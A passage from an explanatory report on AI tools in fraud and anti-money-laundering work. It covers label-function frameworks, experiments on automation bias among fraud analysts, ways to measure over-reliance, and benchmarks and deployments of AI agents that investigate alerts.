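Lang and Poon also found that a common way of proposing rules, choosing words that are much more frequent in one class, often gives poor suggestions that drift from the intended meaning. In a bank, this method could easily propose discriminatory rules. For example, if most of the bank's past reports concerned one immigrant community, the software might suggest treating payment texts in that community's language as a sign of laundering. A bank should therefore use only the version in which a person approves each rule, and give that person time to think about it.

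Conflicts between functions can be more useful than new suggestions. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara describe a phishing email detection system by Lin and colleagues that shows how often functions disagree. One user first asked whether a text contained "a request for social media engagement", then narrowed this to a request to follow someone. An investigator could narrow "unusual payment text" in the same way, for example by comparing the text with the customer's line of business.

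### Could it limit automation bias and profiling?

An investigator who can see the list of criteria can dispute specific ones, for example by noticing that "has never had an alert" is a poor reason to trust a possible straw person. This is difficult to do with only a score of 80. The AI's output also appears alongside the invoices, the company register and the investigator's notes in the same display.

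A view of the evidence without AI output would help investigators. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes a tool with such a view. Researchers developed it with the UK's National Crime Agency to find offences that may be connected. Analysts had asked for automated support with transparent predictions, and wanted to remain responsible for the final decision. The tool shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but analysts can also open a table that doesn't depend on the AI and lists the offenders' behaviour in each crime. A similar table for bank clients could list the facts behind each criterion without the votes or probabilities.

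Visible criteria also make some kinds of profiling easier to detect. If the Dutch childcare-benefit model's citizenship indicator had been a label function, the employees checking applications could have read it, and what-if tests would have shown its effect. For example, if a model flags 200 clients, and switching off a function for foreign nationality reduces this to 140, the tester can check who dropped off the list. If 55 of those 60 clients are foreign nationals, the function was mostly flagging foreign nationals. This safeguard still depends on someone with the authority to remove the function examining it.

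But a readable rule can be biased without mentioning nationality, for example by flagging the money that migrants send home. *Weak Supervision for Real World Graphs* (2025) warns that when keyword-based functions are used to detect organised crime, they can carry their authors' biases into the labels. It recommends that several experts check each function and that the people most affected help design it. Banks will be reluctant to show customers exactly what triggers suspicion, but they could discuss the types of criteria with groups that represent those customers.

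The more serious weakness is that the discriminative model is still a black box. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara write that the investigator's criteria "align perfectly" with the label functions. Even if they do, the prediction comes from a neural network that learned from the functions' votes and can use any other data it receives. It might rely on postcodes that are closely correlated with ethnic origin, although no function mentions either. When every function abstains, no rule explains the prediction, yet these are the clients for whom the bank most needs the model. A sensible precaution would be to mark such predictions clearly and treat them only as a reason to look further.

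The framework also makes agreement between investigator and AI less informative. If a model learns from criteria the investigator wrote, its predictions will tend to match the investigator's judgment, even when that judgment is wrong. This agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Agreement between the transformer and the discriminative model is also less informative, because both depend on the same functions.

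Finally, some of what investigators know doesn't fit into a rule. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara acknowledge that label functions may oversimplify judgements that rest on experience or on knowledge of how an institution works. For example, an investigator may have spoken to the shop's owner and found the explanation oddly rehearsed. The investigator can record that in a case note, but a function that votes "fraud" on rehearsed explanations would wrongly flag some nervous customers.

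### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation for the private account assumed that the functions make unrelated mistakes. This will often be false when investigators write rules about the same suspicion. Suppose a colleague adds a fourth criterion, "receives money from several companies that don't trade with each other". It votes almost the same way as the second criterion and also has an accuracy of 0.7. If the software treats it as independent, the odds rise from 6.2 to 14.5. With a 5% prior, the probability of fraud rises from 25% to 43% without any new evidence.

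Similar functions can also distort the software's accuracy estimates. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right only half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the first five are 100% accurate, because they always agree, and that the other five are 50% accurate. A bank with five versions of one useless rule could similarly end up ignoring its best investigators.

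*Snorkel* can remedy this by looking for functions that vote together too often and allowing for the overlap, which takes about 15 seconds with 100 functions and 10,000 cases. In *DARE*, Chatzimparmpas and Dimara likewise expect the generative model to estimate how the functions' votes are correlated, and they want the display to show investigators where their rules overlap. Showing only conflicts wouldn't reveal near-copies, because they agree with each other.

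The software would also group related rules under a concept. For example, rules about repeated small transfers and amounts just below a threshold would both go under "structuring". In one example, an analyst who sees this grouping changes a rule so that it checks for regular timing instead of the size of the transfers. Seeing five rules under one heading might also prompt the analyst to ask whether they are five separate pieces of evidence.

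### Learning only from the cases someone pursued

Feeding convicted clients back into the AI sounds safe, because a conviction is the strongest confirmation available. But police can convict only people they investigate, and they often learn about them from the bank. Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers among its clients. Half of them split up cash deposits, and half use fake invoices. The bank's criteria are good at spotting cash and poor at spotting invoices:

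- cash launderers reported: 40% of 500 = 200
- invoice launderers reported: 4% of 500 = 20
- convictions, if the police convict 10% of those reported: 20 for cash and 2 for invoices

In the "ground truth", ten of every eleven launderers use cash, when the real share is half. Retraining on these cases would strengthen the cash criteria but do little to help find the 480 invoice launderers the bank hasn't reported. If the bank also assumes that everyone it didn't report is legitimate, it will teach the model that fake invoices are normal. Selecting people by nationality can produce data that seem to justify the selection in the same way, as the Dutch childcare-benefit example showed.

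Banks also rarely learn of a conviction promptly, if at all, according to *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating bank data with realistic flaws. By the time they do, launderers may have changed their methods. Investigators wrongly close some cases too, and these are recorded as legitimate. The tool can imitate such errors by mislabelling some accounts, for example those connected to known launderers. Before a bank relies on a model, the model's developer could use the tool to test how many wrong labels it can tolerate.

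Weak supervision helps here because it allows uncertain labels. A bank could treat a conviction as near-certain fraud, a suspicious activity report as probable fraud, and an account that nobody examined as unknown. The bank should also investigate some accounts that its criteria didn't select. A purely random sample would find very few launderers, so the bank could add accounts on which the two models disagree or every labeling function abstains. These additions wouldn't give an unbiased estimate of how much laundering the bank misses, but they might reveal a method that nobody had written a criterion for.

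### Tests of the design so far

The 2026 paper includes a small trial on a simulated AML dataset of roughly five million transactions, 0.1% of which are labelled as laundering. A decision maker wrote a criterion in plain English to flag money that returns to the account it started from. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, turned this into a label function, which flagged 1.92% of the transactions in a subset containing a fifth of the data.

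Chatzimparmpas and Dimara present this as a sign that the approach is feasible, and don't report how many of the flags were right. The figures do set an upper limit, if laundering was as common in the subset as in the whole dataset:

- transactions flagged: 1.92% of 1,000,000 = 19,200
- laundering transactions: 0.1% of 1,000,000 = 1,000
- highest possible share of correct flags: 1,000 / 19,200 ≈ 5%

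At least 95% of the flags would therefore have been false. An imperfect function can still be useful in combination with others, but the trial doesn't show that the combination would be accurate. The language model also generated other criteria, such as flagging transactions above €50,000 in which the sender and receiver use the same currency. The decision maker reviewed and refined these criteria. The €50,000 criterion needed refining because it would flag many ordinary house purchases.

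Nguyen (2025), a master's student whom Chatzimparmpas supervised, tested a prototype with ten participants, who wrote label functions for synthetic AML data, some with help from a language model and some without. Those with help finished faster and gave the tool a higher average usability score. With so few people, one quick participant could have accounted for much of the difference in time, and writing rules faster doesn't necessarily make them better at finding launderers.

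The participants' comments are more informative. People who were unsure how to write a function wanted a clearer explanation of the AI's reasoning. Some participants found its suggestions simplistic, or less useful once they had their own understanding of the task. The AI's help may therefore suit beginners best, but they are also the least able to tell when a suggested rule is bad.

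## Experiments on how fraud analysts use AI scores and explanations

In two experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from a large online retailer, sometimes with an AI model's fraud score and sometimes with both the score and an explanation of it. The score made them faster both times. Adding an explanation to the score didn't measurably improve their decisions, although the analysts felt more confident with one. Neither experiment measured automation bias directly, so most of the evidence on it comes from other fields.

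### The first experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied how fraud analysts reviewed purchases in the middle of a retailer's risk scale. The retailer's software automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, so the analysts mostly see uncertain cases. The researchers chose a sample in which about half the purchases were fraudulent. They first showed the analysts only the customer and payment data, then added the risk score, and finally added an explanation from one of three methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

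| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

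With the score, the analysts were 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. The drop was statistically significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). The explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

On a small set of purchases that all three analysts reviewed, pairs of analysts made the same decision 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it. This suggests that they didn't simply follow the score, which should have made them agree more. The score was a number rather than a recommendation, so each analyst may have interpreted it differently.

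### How the explanations work, and why they disagree

The retailer's model was a type of random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a purchase, such as whether the phone is new, and the forest combines the trees' results. For each purchase, the analysts saw the six features that had most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

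Suppose that an average purchase scores 20, and that one made from a new phone at 3 a.m. scores 80. Knowing only that the phone is new would raise the score to 50, and knowing only the hour would raise it to 30. The methods divide up the extra 60 points in different ways:

- TreeInterpreter follows the purchase down each tree and credits each question with the change in score that comes after it. If every tree asks about the phone first, the phone gets 30 points (from 20 to 50) and the hour gets 30 (from 50 to 80).
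- SHAP averages over every order in which the features could come. The phone adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so it gets 40. The hour gets 20.
- LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the purchase, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights depend partly on which copies it happens to make.

TreeInterpreter rates the phone and the hour as equally important, while SHAP rates the phone as twice as important as the hour. Both results are valid because each method measures something slightly different. In the experiment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half of their six features on average, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter. LIME also gave the same feature as a reason in nearly 90% of its explanations, which may be why the analysts liked it least.

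Explanation methods can even differ on whether a feature is suspicious. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) describes a financial institution's model for spotting fraudulent invoices, in which low values of one index meant high risk. The paper's own method correctly gave the index a negative weight for most invoices, but LIME gave it a positive weight for many. An investigator who relied on LIME could have misread a high value as a sign of fraud.

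People may not notice such conflicts. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk explained a Dutch insurer's model for sick-leave fraud using a feature ranking, what-if changes and simplified rules, which each picked out different features as important. The insurer's five fraud experts and its data scientists still trusted the explanations and did not question them, "even when provoked". The fraud experts also mistook the correlations described in the explanations for causes. Collaris and colleagues did not measure decisions, so it's unclear how many errors this trust would have caused.

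### A second experiment with a realistic fraud rate

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three analysts again, on a task more like their job. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the real rate among the cases analysts reviewed, and analysts could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. Two new conditions used placebo explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

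The researchers also counted the money lost. They assumed that a legitimate customer would later spend three times the value of the current purchase, so a $100 purchase was worth $400 in all. The two kinds of error had different costs:

- blocking a legitimate $100 purchase: a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of later sales = $50 + $30 = $80
- approving a fraudulent $100 purchase: $300, for the lost goods, fees, possible penalties and the fraudsters it may attract

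"Dollar regret" is the total cost of the errors as a share of what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
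| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy, because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases. It made no significant difference to dollar regret, which depends more on missed fraud. It also saved about 28 seconds per purchase. About 22 of those seconds came from a fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the researchers added ten minutes for each escalation. They also assumed that the senior analyst was always right.

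The real explanations slowed the analysts down by 6 to 16 seconds compared with the score alone, and did not significantly improve their decisions on any measure. The placebos gave similar results. Yet the analysts were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, up from 24% with only the score. Their confidence fell with the placebos, so they could tell that these were poor, but they didn't escalate more cases.

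The explanations may have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with explanations. But each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference was roughly eight frauds, and it wasn't statistically significant. An experiment of this size could miss a moderate harm or benefit.

### Why the results differed

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic design, especially the fraud rate. Analysts who are used to mostly legitimate purchases will approve too many when half are fraudulent. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. Approving every purchase in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases were of similar value, it would have produced a dollar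 regret of about 13%, worse than the analysts' in any condition.

The fraud rate doesn't explain everything. If the first experiment's error rates had applied to a sample with 15% fraud, the analysts would still have been less accurate with the score (72%) than without it (77%). Chance probably played a part, since the percentages in the first experiment correspond to only 17 wrongly blocked purchases out of 108 without the score and 18 out of 92 with it.

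The analysts also had more practice by the second experiment. In both experiments, they worked first without the score, then with it, then with explanations, so practice may also explain some of the extra speed. The second experiment is the better guide to everyday fraud work because of its fraud rate, its larger samples and the option to escalate. But it still involved three people at one company, who took about a minute to review each card purchase. An anti-money-laundering (AML) investigation can take hours, and explanations might be more useful there.

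The AML studies mostly report what investigators thought of a tool. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI-drafted suspicious activity reports and estimated the time savings at 61%. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts who had used AI-written case summaries for a month said the summaries made triage easier. Both results are encouraging, but the retailer's analysts also rated explanations highly when the explanations didn't improve their work.

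### What an agreement rate hides

Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI outputs that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones they reject. Calculating either requires knowing which outputs were correct.

Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Three reviewers each examine all of them, and each agrees with 95%:

| Reviewer | Right alerts confirmed | Wrong alerts confirmed | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
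|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 905 | 45 | 95% | 90% | 4.7% |
| C | 900 | 50 | 95% | 100% | 5.3% |

Reviewer A judged every alert correctly. Reviewer B did no better than someone rejecting one alert in 20 at random. Reviewer C cleared 50 guilty customers and no innocent ones. A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the three apart, even knowing that 95% of the alerts were right.

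Over-reliance doesn't prove automation bias either. Reviewer C might have made the same 50 mistakes without the software, because the evidence was misleading. The bank could check this by recording each reviewer's judgement before and after they see the AI's output. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this kind of comparison to measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. If reviewer C had first rejected 30 of the 50 wrong alerts and then confirmed them after seeing the score, the score probably caused those 30 mistakes.

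The retailer experiments compared analysts' results with and without AI, but did not record their first judgements. This is a common shortcut, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The comparison shows whether the AI helped overall, but not how often analysts followed it when it was wrong.

An agreement rate also leaves out fraud that the software didn't flag, so it can't show whether investigators miss it too. Over-reliance is even harder to measure in AML, where the right answer is often unknown. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about fairness in hiring, where it is hard to establish that a machine unduly influenced somebody if people disagree about the right decision.

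### People who oversee biased AI

Controlled studies of hiring and lending show that biased recommendations can change people's decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates to interview. The candidates were about equally qualified, and their names and affiliations indicated their race. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations, or recommendations that favoured neither group. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Previous experience with hiring or AI made no apparent difference.

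The candidates were so similar that following the AI didn't mean overlooking a better applicant. The closest parallel in fraud work is an ambiguous alert, such as when two customers' transactions look equally odd and the software flags only the one with a foreign name. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that many reviewers would go along with the software. The results are weaker evidence about cases where an invoice plainly clears the customer.

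*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking. They chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well their choices turned out. Some had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had help from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

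The participants did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. But the AI still affected the outcome. The participants favoured women when they decided without an AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the discriminatory AI.

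Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The participants ignored much good advice, yet their decisions still reflected some of the software's discrimination, so a bank can't assume that investigators who often overrule such software are unaffected by its biases. The result also supports Green's objection that oversight rules rely on people to catch errors they are bad at catching. Fraud investigators do have an advantage over these participants, who had only a few facts about each applicant and couldn't ask for more.

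Relying too little on AI may even be a more common problem than relying too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that reached this conclusion across many uses of AI. In a fraud team, too little reliance would mean that analysts dismiss correct alerts, which is a natural response to a queue full of false ones.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

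A fraud score has more in common with the older AI systems in the team's previous review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. It covered 106 experiments and found the same pattern, with clear losses in tasks where people chose between fixed options. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. One study in the review tested two tasks in the same way:

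| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong. An investigator who can call the customer has evidence the model lacks, and so is more like the bird experts than an investigator with five minutes and the same data as the model, who is closer to someone guessing at hotel reviews. Neither retailer experiment tested the model alone on the analysts' cases, so it isn't clear which group those analysts belonged to.

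The 2024 review found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 review found that they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Feedback may matter more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. These are correlations between experiments that differed in many other ways, but they fit what the retailer's analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues. The analysts normally received regular feedback, including on specific mistakes, but got none in the experiment.

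Most of this research involves people who are new to the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that properly measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of those used novices. Attempts to improve reliance in these studies had mixed results, with seven studies reporting a benefit, five reporting harm and six finding no clear effect.

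### Remedies and what they cost

One way to reduce automation bias is to have investigators decide before they see the score. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which this and similar interruptions reduced the bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment where 373 people judged patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed, especially among participants who didn't enjoy thinking hard.

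The retailer's analysts took about 28 seconds longer per purchase without the score. For the six reviewers with 10,890 alerts in the earlier example, an extra 28 seconds per alert comes to about 85 hours, or 9% of the team's month. They would need a little more time to look at the score afterwards and reconsider. Hiding the score also wouldn't make the first judgement fully independent, because an investigator who opens an alert already knows that the software flagged something. Adding some ordinary transactions to the queue would help, but would take even more time.

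A short pause would take less of reviewers' time. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice, and this reduced over-reliance. Ten seconds on each of the 10,890 alerts would take about 30 hours, or less if the bank applied the pause only to reviewers who trusted the software too much. The pause would not help reviewers who trust the software too little, and an "AI is thinking" message meant to help people with low trust in the same study didn't work.

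Investigators could also look for evidence against the alert. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. However, people found the most effective measures the most frustrating. Investigators who had to type a reason why each alert might be wrong would probably soon start pasting in the same text.

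Explanations would be easier to check if the screen showed the evidence behind them. Across five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation such as "unusual location" is hard to check, but an analyst can quickly read a train ticket to the same city. The retailer's analysts similarly wanted explanations that they could quickly compare with the rest of the data. The crime analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* already often checked the AI's suggestions against the tool's AI-free table.

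Analysts can also judge an alert by comparing it with past cases. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) showed fraud analysts at a Dutch bank earlier alerts that the model had flagged for similar reasons. If eight of the ten most similar alerts were false, the analyst has a good reason to doubt the new one. The analysts found the display useful and easy to use, but it could also pass on an earlier investigator's mistakes.

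A team can measure over-reliance directly by slipping known false alerts into the queue, such as purchases that the cardholder has since confirmed. If each of the six reviewers gets 20 of these a month and spends five minutes on each, the test takes ten hours a month, about 1% of the team's time. A reviewer who wrongly confirms five of the 20 as fraud has an apparent over-reliance rate of 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If the whole team wrongly confirms 30 of 120, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 34%.

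None of these studies tested whether planted cases make fraud investigators more careful. The best reason to expect that they would is that feedback is linked to better performance, so the bank should tell reviewers which cases they got wrong. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In anti-money laundering, the bank will know the right answer mainly for the clearer cases, so reviewers' results on planted cases may overstate how well they handle difficult ones.

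The remedy with the most potential is to send each case to whoever is likeliest to get it right. Suppose a bank has 1,000 cases. In 600 of them, which are card purchases, the model is right 90% of the time and investigators 80%. In the other 400, which are business payments, the model is right 60% of the time and investigators 80%:

- model decides everything: 540 + 240 = 780 correct
- investigators decide everything: 480 + 320 = 800 correct
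- model decides card purchases, investigators decide business payments: 540 + 320 = 860 correct

The third arrangement is the most accurate, and it also means investigators don't have to review 60% of the cases. The retailer already used a version of this arrangement, in which its software approved 82% of purchases and declined 3% based on the score alone. Sharma also proposes a policy for deciding which fraud cases to resolve automatically and which to send to human reviewers, based partly on whether an AI agent agrees with the model.

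Experimental evidence for dividing work between people and AI is promising but limited. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain was small and could have been due to chance. In their 2026 review, some division of labour was associated with better results, but they warn that this doesn't show what caused the improvement.

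Routing also has legal limits. From July 2027, a bank in the EU won't be able to leave the decision to refuse a customer to software just because the software is more accurate. To estimate the 90% and 80% figures, the bank would also still need investigators to review a random sample of card purchases, including ones that raised no alert. Without that sample, it wouldn't notice if criminals changed their methods and the model's figure fell from 90% to 70%.

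## AI agents that investigate alerts

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses some of them itself, such as which records to look up next. In autumn 2026 the British bank Starling began using one that investigates an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Other banks use similar software to prepare cases for investigators, who check a finished write-up for accuracy instead of gathering the evidence themselves.

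### Starling's 17-second investigator

The payments news site The Paypers reports that Starling's agent takes an alert from the bank's monitoring systems, investigates it, writes the audit trail and decides the outcome in a single pass. Starling built the agent into its core banking system, so it can look up a customer's history and live activity without waiting for other programs. One copy would take about 51 hours to get through the 10,890 alerts in the earlier example, which took six reviewers a month.

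Starling has not disclosed how many alerts the agent handles, how often it is wrong, how long investigations took before it was introduced, whether it runs on another company's language model, or how many of its decisions people review. The bank's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), does not appear to have said publicly how many decisions people review either. Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, expects financial-crime work to depend on AI agents rather than larger teams of analysts. This suggests, but does not establish, that human review is light.

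Human review matters most for the alerts that the agent closes. A person presumably reads each case it escalates, but a closed alert may never reach anyone, including the bank's nominated officer. If the agent closed 9,000 of the 10,890 alerts and was wrong about 1% of those, it would have dismissed 90 real cases, and a person who re-examined 500 closed alerts at random would expect to find five. Starling could publish the error rate from such a sample without revealing anything useful to criminals.

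Starling may have excellent data on the new agent, but the bank's history gives outsiders some reason to ask for it. The FCA fined the bank in 2024 for more than the incomplete sanctions screening described in the first section. According to The Paypers, Starling also had no management information on the volume of its sanctions alerts and no formal method for testing its screening systems. PYMNTS's *Starling CEO Departing After 2 Years With Digital Bank* (2026) adds that the bank was still emerging from restrictions dating from 2021 when it published its results in May.

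If nobody reviews the agent's decisions, Starling is unusual. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but most of these only recommended actions. Only 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from 105 firms, so 2% is about two firms, and the findings do not describe the whole sector.

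The FCA also published examples of good and poor AI practice that month. It wants humans to oversee AI systems and senior managers to be personally responsible for them, and it will extend its major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. In late November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms that deploy agents.

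FIS, a US supplier of banking software, has built a more cautious AML agent on Anthropic's Claude models. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports that the agent only makes recommendations and that an analyst must confirm every closure. Each statement in the agent's write-up links to the record, document or cheque image behind it. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, is now deploying it.

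### How well agents judge alerts and trace money

The best evidence on how well current models investigate AML alerts comes from L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. Bretton tested 14 models on 79 first-line investigations, the initial reviews that end with a decision on whether to escalate. A model passed an investigation only if it made the correct decision and wrote an accurate record that a bank could defend. Randall (2026) reports in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* that Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 43%. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%. Anthropic and OpenAI both have newer models, so the top score may soon be beaten.

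The average across all 14 models was lower. Of every 100 attempts:

- 28 passed
- 37 matched the human analysts' decision but had an inadequate record
- 35 reached a different decision from the human analysts

Investigators could easily approve the 37 by mistake, because someone who agrees with the decision has little reason to check the record line by line. The bank would then keep a faulty record, which the next investigator to look at the customer may rely on.

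For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than misreadings of the data, so a model could find the warning signs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Models passed only 13% of attempts at cases with ten or more counterparties, and 24 of the 79 cases were not passed by any model. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they made needless ones. A bank might not notice missed escalations for a long time, because a wrongly closed alert produces no complaint and shortens the queue.

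The 65% agreement with human analysts may be better than it sounds, since pairs of professional fraud analysts in the first retailer experiment made the same decision on only 63% to 77% of purchases. AML cases are a different task, but people surely disagree about those too. Randall doesn't give a pass rate for human analysts, and some of their records might also have failed.

Bretton has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI agents to banks and offers to replace outsourced case handling at half the price per case (Bretton AI, *AI-native managed services for AML*). It benefits when general-purpose models score poorly, because its product adds controls to such models, including fixed rules and mandatory human review before final decisions (The Paypers, *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*). This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a group with no commercial interest should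 repeat the test.

The benchmark also casts doubt on one of Bretton AI's own selling points, that escalations at one client fell by about 95%. If the alerts stayed much the same and more than 5% of the earlier escalations were justified, some customers who needed a closer look no longer got one. The bank would need to check the alerts the agent closed before treating the fall as an improvement.

Agents seem to be better at tracing money once somebody knows that a crime took place. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests such tracing on 24 real cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent starts with a few known transfers, searches for others, chooses which branches to follow and submits a list of those it classifies as part of the case. The researchers compare this list with labels from earlier investigations,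 which the agent can't see.

With GPT-6 Astra, their agent averaged 81% precision, meaning that 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct. On average, 85% of the relevant transfers turned up somewhere in its searches. But an agent can find a transfer and then leave it out. Suppose a case has 100 relevant transfers. The agent's searches return 85 of them, and it submits 60 of those along with 14 irrelevant ones:

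- precision: 60 / 74 = 81%
- relevant transfers that its searches found: 85%
- relevant transfers in its final list: 60%

An investigator who reads only the final list won't know about the 25 transfers that the agent found and dropped. Fu and colleagues record every search result to measure such omissions. In the large Bybit exchange case, models with similar precision differed substantially in how many of the relevant transfers they kept.

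GPT-6 Astra's 81% here and its 34% in Bretton's test aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but the difference is consistent with Bretton's finding about judgement. In the cryptocurrency cases, a theft has already happened and the agent has to work out where the money went, mostly from public records. A bank's agent has to decide whether anything is wrong, which may depend on a private fact about the customer. Banks therefore have better grounds for letting an agent trace funds than for letting it close a case.

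### Sending disagreements to a person

A bank could save investigators' time by sending them only the cases on which an agent and a fraud classifier disagree. Sharma tried this with the agent described in the first section, which was right less often than the classifier it reviewed. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024, and had access to the transaction's details, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the linked accounts, and similar past cases. It could answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

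The agent did not escalate any of the 60 test cases, so Sharma later added a rule. A case goes to a person if the agent contradicts the classifier and the classifier was fairly confident, with a score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35.

In one case, 411,566.70 (in the dataset's unnamed currency) went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier estimated the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent noted that nine senders could be suspicious but judged the transaction legitimate because it resembled a past legitimate case more closely than a past fraud. The transaction was fraudulent, and the rule sent it to a person. The agent disagreed with the classifier eight times, each time using a similar argument, and was wrong six times.

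The rule would have sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent was wrong about both. That looks efficient, but it helps to count the correct decisions overall, assuming that the person always gets the case right:

- classifier alone: 43 of 60
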